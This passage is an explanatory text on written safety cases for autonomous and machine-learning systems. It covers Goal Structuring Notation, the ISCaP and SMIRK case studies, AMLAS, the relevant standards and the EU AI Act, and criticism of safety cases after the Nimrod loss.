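Agents have an advantage over driving networks because their dangerous actions often pass through a single point where ordinary code can check them. If the code blocks every refund above £50 until a clerk approves it, the agent cannot issue a larger refund by itself. For that hazard, the team can concentrate its tests on the code and the clerk, provided the agent has no other way to send money and cannot split one large refund into many small ones.

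## Written safety cases and what regulators require

A team that has tested only some of a system's components has to convince someone else, such as a regulator or a customer, that those tests were enough. Engineers usually make this argument in a safety case. A good safety case lets an outsider find the weakest step in the argument without repeating the work.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which each shape holds one statement and arrows lead from a claim down to whatever supports it. Here are its main elements, with examples for the invented car that has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a predictor:

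| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The car fails to brake in fewer than one pedestrian encounter in 500 |
| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Divide the claim according to the fault tree |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of 3,000 predictor tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | City streets, daylight, no snow |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The brakes work |
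| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the team trusts the fault tree |

A diamond under a goal marks a claim that still lacks support. An "away goal" refers to a claim argued in another document, so a supplier can write the case for its detector and the car maker can build on it. Some teams prefer a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap between two sample claims in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. The first claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The templates do not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues adopt a remedy from the computer scientist John Rushby, which is to make every step inside the case deductive.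 If the lowest claims are true, the top claim must then be true, and the only uncertainty is in the evidence for those lowest claims.

### The claims behind a partial test

An argument from some components to the whole system needs at least six claims. For each claim, the table gives possible support in the invented car and a discovery that would undermine the claim.

| Claim | Possible support | What would undermine it |
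|---|---|---|
| The component boundaries are sound | A list of interfaces that assigns every processing step to a component | An image buffer that drops frames and belongs to no component |
| The hazard analysis found every important route to the hazard | A fault tree, an STPA study and a second team's list | A near miss by a route that is not in the tree |
| The chosen components meet requirements derived from the hazard | Detector and predictor tests | A requirement about single images, when the danger comes from long runs of misses |
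| Other grounds cover the untested remainder | A proof for the brake controller, or years of service | A service record from much slower vehicles |
| The assumptions at each interface hold in use | Logs of delays and sensor faults | Positions that reach the planner late in crowded streets |
| Whole-system checks agree with the predictions | Closed-loop runs in which the car brakes where the model predicts | Braking that repeatedly starts ten metres late |

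*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls entries like those in the last column "argument defeaters" and includes templates for them, so reviewers can record doubts in the safety case. Its developers held two workshops on defeaters with British defence bodies and specialists from the United States and Germany.

The argument fails if any of the six claims is false. A team that is 95% sure of each claim can be only about 70% sure that all six are true, if it makes no assumption about how the doubts overlap (1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70). Testing the chosen components more heavily strengthens the evidence for only part of the third claim. The other part is that the requirements are the right ones, which is the weakest point of the argument in both published cases below.

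### A perception case for a stopped car

Salay and colleagues designed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) to connect a safety target for a vehicle with requirements for its perception software. It assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed. The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by a perception error. The case then divides this probability among hazardous situations:

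P(crash) ≤ residual + Σ (exposure × error rate × crash rate)

For each situation, exposure is how often it occurs, the error rate is how often perception then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is how often that sequence ends in a crash. The residual covers situations that nobody listed.

Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar scans a second. They calculated from physics and simulation that an interruption in braking becomes dangerous after 0.48 seconds, or five scans. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 scans.

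PointPillars missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scans and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these figures to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error, then used the binomial formula to calculate the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 scans.

| Quantity | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.0022 | Assumes one such approach every 500 metres |
| Error rate | 0.0001 | Scan tests and the binomial formula |
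| Crash rate | 1 | Worst-case assumption |
| Limit for this situation | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per moment | Product of the three |

The limit sounds very small because it applies to a moment lasting a tenth of a second. With two approaches per kilometre, it permits about one crash every 5,000 km. This does not mean the car is that dangerous, since Salay and colleagues make several pessimistic assumptions and leave the acceptable level to the main safety case. But the example shows why a safety case should state its result in units that readers can compare with something familiar.

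The argument depends most on the binomial formula, which assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but acknowledge that it fails for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. If only one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it, the error rate rises from the published 0.0001 to 0.0011. If every miss lasts for the whole approach, the rate is about 0.07. No experiment in the example supports the independence assumption. A team could test it by recording complete approaches and counting those with 14 or more misses.

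The residual is also hard to support. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US government list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. But the list describes crashes with human drivers, so it would not reveal a fault like the discarded tracking history in Tempe.

Despite these weaknesses, the structure helps the team decide what to test. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated error rate because their limit is based on only 67 scans, even though the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. If the team tested as many crowded scans as ordinary ones and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the overall limit would fall to about a ninth of its current value. An average detection score would not have shown the need for more crowded scans. If the team replaces the detector, it has to change only the lowest claims and can keep the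 rest of the case.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

The best-known method for writing a safety case about a learned component comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component.
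2. Turn them into requirements that a trained model can meet.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Integrate it and test the system.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) and its extension AMLAS-r among the recent methods for systems with learned components. Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

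AMLAS begins after someone else has analysed the hazards. In the safety case for the component, the team assumes that the requirements it receives are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues want the case for the whole system to justify that assumption. They also allow a lighter requirement where a part without machine learning provides a backup. AMLAS therefore gives a team a good way to study a component it has already chosen, but the team needs to find its reasons for choosing that component elsewhere.

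In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network classifies the object in a camera image as a pedestrian or not, and a second network rejects images that look unlike the training data. If the object is classified as a pedestrian and the image is not rejected, the car brakes fully. The setting is a single-lane country road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents, data sets and other items.

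Participants in a workshop identified two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else. The system requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements for the learned component are much looser and allow it, for example, to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

The safety case includes no calculation of how often a car that meets the 7% limit would fail to brake. As with the runway-sign detector, that rate depends on whether the misses are scattered or always involve the same people. Borg and colleagues adapted the limits from earlier research and an AMLAS example, checked the requirements in a formal inspection, and then tested the whole system. The argument depends mostly on the step from the system requirement to the component's limits, which is supported mainly by expert judgement.

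The whole-system tests help, but they are few. In all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking as soon as the radar reported danger, and it also passed the same scenarios with small random changes. Fifty successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, even if testers had drawn the scenarios at random from real use.

In two of the 25 planned scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian. Both counted as successes because the requirement is only that the car begin braking. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had slowed only to 15.99 m/s when it hit her. This is odd, because even moderate braking for the second or so available would have slowed it by about 4 m/s. The radar may have reported the danger late. The test would not have recorded this, because it measured the delay only from the radar's report. The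 safety case covers the pedestrian recognition component but not the radar.

SMIRK's second network also deserves more attention than the summary results suggest. On the verification images within 50 metres, it had this effect:

| | First network alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 178 | 21 |
| Missed pedestrians | 165 | 2,927 |

The second network removes most false detections, as its designers intended, but it also makes misses about 18 times as common. SMIRK does not brake for a pedestrian whose image this network rejects. The three pedestrians in the verification data were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, and the worker accounted for 92% of the extra misses. Developers had trained the system on three adults in casual or business clothes, so the second network probably rejected images of the worker because the clothing differed from the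 training data. The miss rate was still below the 7% limit. A runtime monitor can thus reduce one hazard and increase another while every component still appears to meet its requirements.

Of the two published cases, ISCaP connects the detector's errors to a crash rate but does not test the prediction on a whole vehicle, while SMIRK includes whole-system tests but no calculation to check the results against. A persuasive argument from tested components would need both the calculation and the whole-system tests.

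### What the standards and the EU AI Act ask

Regulators and standards bodies rarely tell a developer which components to test. Most require a process for working it out.

| Document | Covers | What it asks about components |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | Trace hazardous behaviour to its triggering conditions, even when nothing is broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Derive requirements for AI parts from the vehicle's safety requirements |
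| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products | Argue for the safety of the whole product |
| EASA concept paper (2024 issue) | Machine learning in aviation | Draw a boundary around each learned unit and trace its requirements to the system |
| ARP6983/ED-324, drafted by SAE and EUROCAE | Machine learning in aviation | Follow a development process for a similar bounded unit |
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI in products and services in the European Union | Decide whether a part is legally a "safety component" |

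ISO 21448 is the most directly useful standard for choosing components in a car, because under it a component matters if it contributes to a hazard, whether or not it contains a neural network. According to Borg and colleagues, engineers verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter them.

The standard also requires test data that approximate the real world well. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that it gives no practical guidance on collecting such data, and they propose adding examples that are likely to expose defects. In trials on a stop-sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks, the added examples lowered the measured performance, as intended. A team that must reach a fixed score therefore has an incentive to leave difficult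 examples out, so a safety case should explain how the team chose its test data as well as report the score.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals more specifically with AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full international standard. It calls for the developer to argue that the AI parts meet requirements derived from the vehicle, so it addresses the same gap Salay and colleagues were trying to close.

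UL 4600 makes it hardest to ignore untested components. The National Academies committee describes it as a way to document all aspects of an autonomous system's safety, with evidence and reasoning for every claim. A developer can leave a component untested, but the safety case for the whole product must then give another reason to trust that component.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for applications that assist a human. EASA later extended the guidance to systems that share tasks with a human. The guidance's basic unit is a "constituent", which contains one or more trained models and can include other hardware and software. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard uses a similar unit. Both therefore accept a boundary like Pai's, and a developer would struggle to meet either with test scores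 for the network alone.

The EU AI Act uses the word "component" for a different purpose, as part of its test for whether an AI system is high-risk. A part is a safety component if it performs a safety function or its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. For cars and aircraft, the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves most detailed requirements to the separate laws for those products.

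The legal definition of a safety component is a poor substitute for a fault tree because it gives no direct guidance on backups, such as the invented car's second detector, and doesn't distinguish degrees of importance. The predictor's Birnbaum importance is about 50 times the camera's, but a lawyer could reasonably call both safety components. A developer can use the definition to find out which duties apply, but still needs a hazard analysis to decide how to divide its tests among components.

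### The National Academies' findings and newer AI systems

A National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because training trades accuracy on rare events for accuracy on common ones. It recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, requiring lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm, and having a separate verification team collect its own data.

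Developers often rely on a novelty detector, which is supposed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but they can test it only on novelties they have already thought of. The committee therefore concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples represent future ones. For example, SMIRK's second network correctly rejected every simple geometric shape in the system tests, but this is little evidence that it would reject a deer. The same network also rejected many images of a person in work clothes.

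The committee also found that methods for evaluating complete systems in their real setting are less developed than methods for evaluating individual models. It called for research on the whole life of a system, including integration and operation, and for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Teams working now will therefore often need purpose-built tests for the sixth claim, that predictions agree with whole-system behaviour.

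Safety cases are even harder to write for systems that use language models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. The company that runs the system may not control the model, which its supplier can change without notice.

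Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases, and provide reusable patterns. One pattern compares the AI system with the process it would replace, because a regulator may be able to judge whether the system is worse than existing practice even without a correct answer for each decision. They apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

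The comparison is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim. If no one has measured how often human evaluators make serious mistakes, "no worse than now" doesn't establish a failure rate. An AI system might also make about as many mistakes as people do but repeat the same one across thousands of decisions. Lee and colleagues' warning about suppliers applies more immediately to the refund agent described earlier. If its language model can change overnight, the safety case should name the tested version and state what happens when that version is no longer available. A payment limit enforced by ordinary code would be much more likely to remain valid after such a change than a test score.

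Lee and colleagues also envisage software that updates a safety case as new test results arrive, a separate tool for regulators to check it, and a registry of approved versions. This could make outdated evidence easier to spot. It would not correct a bad inference, because software can update a detector's score even if the score has nothing to do with the hazard.

### Evidence that safety cases work

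Hardly any research compares accident rates with and without safety cases, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from individual failures and from examining published safety cases.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long.

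Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, because a team that has to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have the team look for ways the system could cause harm. The Nimrod review fits this criticism, although one disaster cannot show how common the problem is. Haddon-Cave recommended reforming the practice rather than abandoning it, with shorter documents called "risk cases" written by people who know the aircraft. Listing defeaters is another reasonable answer if someone with no stake in the result writes them.

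Review does not catch everything either. SMIRK's documents went through workshops, two formal inspections and peer review. The inspections were useful, and one of them added two missing requirements about pedestrians' size and appearance. But at least two problems remain in the published case:

- One requirement states that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian more than once. The results are instead compared with a limit of 3% of sequences. The complete component exceeded one miss in 2.3% of them, so it passes the limit in the results and fails the requirement as written.
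- Borg and colleagues describe their 25 pedestrian scenarios as covering every pair of test settings. They used six pedestrians and five walking directions, which already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one. The published list contains 21 of the 30. Only the businesswoman ever comes straight towards the car.

The first problem may be a misprint in one of the two places. Neither problem shows that SMIRK is a particularly bad safety case, and Borg and colleagues deserve credit for publishing enough detail for others to find them. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so similar mistakes in those are much harder to detect.

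The conflicting severity ratings from the two British defence contractors suggest that reviewers can also disagree about the same evidence. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this because they come from the teams' own analyses, but people who review a finished safety case have to make the same kinds of judgement.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement by attaching a number to each claim and using those numbers to calculate confidence in the conclusion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a study of 12 such methods. Supporters had usually illustrated a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway varied the examples and found that every method could give an implausible answer. They concluded that the methods needed much better validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

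Suppose, for example, that a method averages the confidence in the six claims behind a partial test. If five of them score 0.99 and the claim about hazards scores zero, the average is 0.825, even though the argument has failed.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the safety case templates, accept much of the criticism but still see a use for probabilities. They would first check that the argument is logically sound and that reviewers have dealt with the known defeaters. They would then estimate probabilities, mainly to find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. This avoids the worst result of averaging, because an argument with a missing claim would fail the first check, provided reviewers notice that the claim is missing.

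Numbers based on counted failures, such as the miss rates in ISCaP, are better supported than an expert's score for how convincing a paragraph is. For an argument from tested components, it is probably safest to judge each of the six claims separately and draw a conclusion no stronger than the weakest claim allows.
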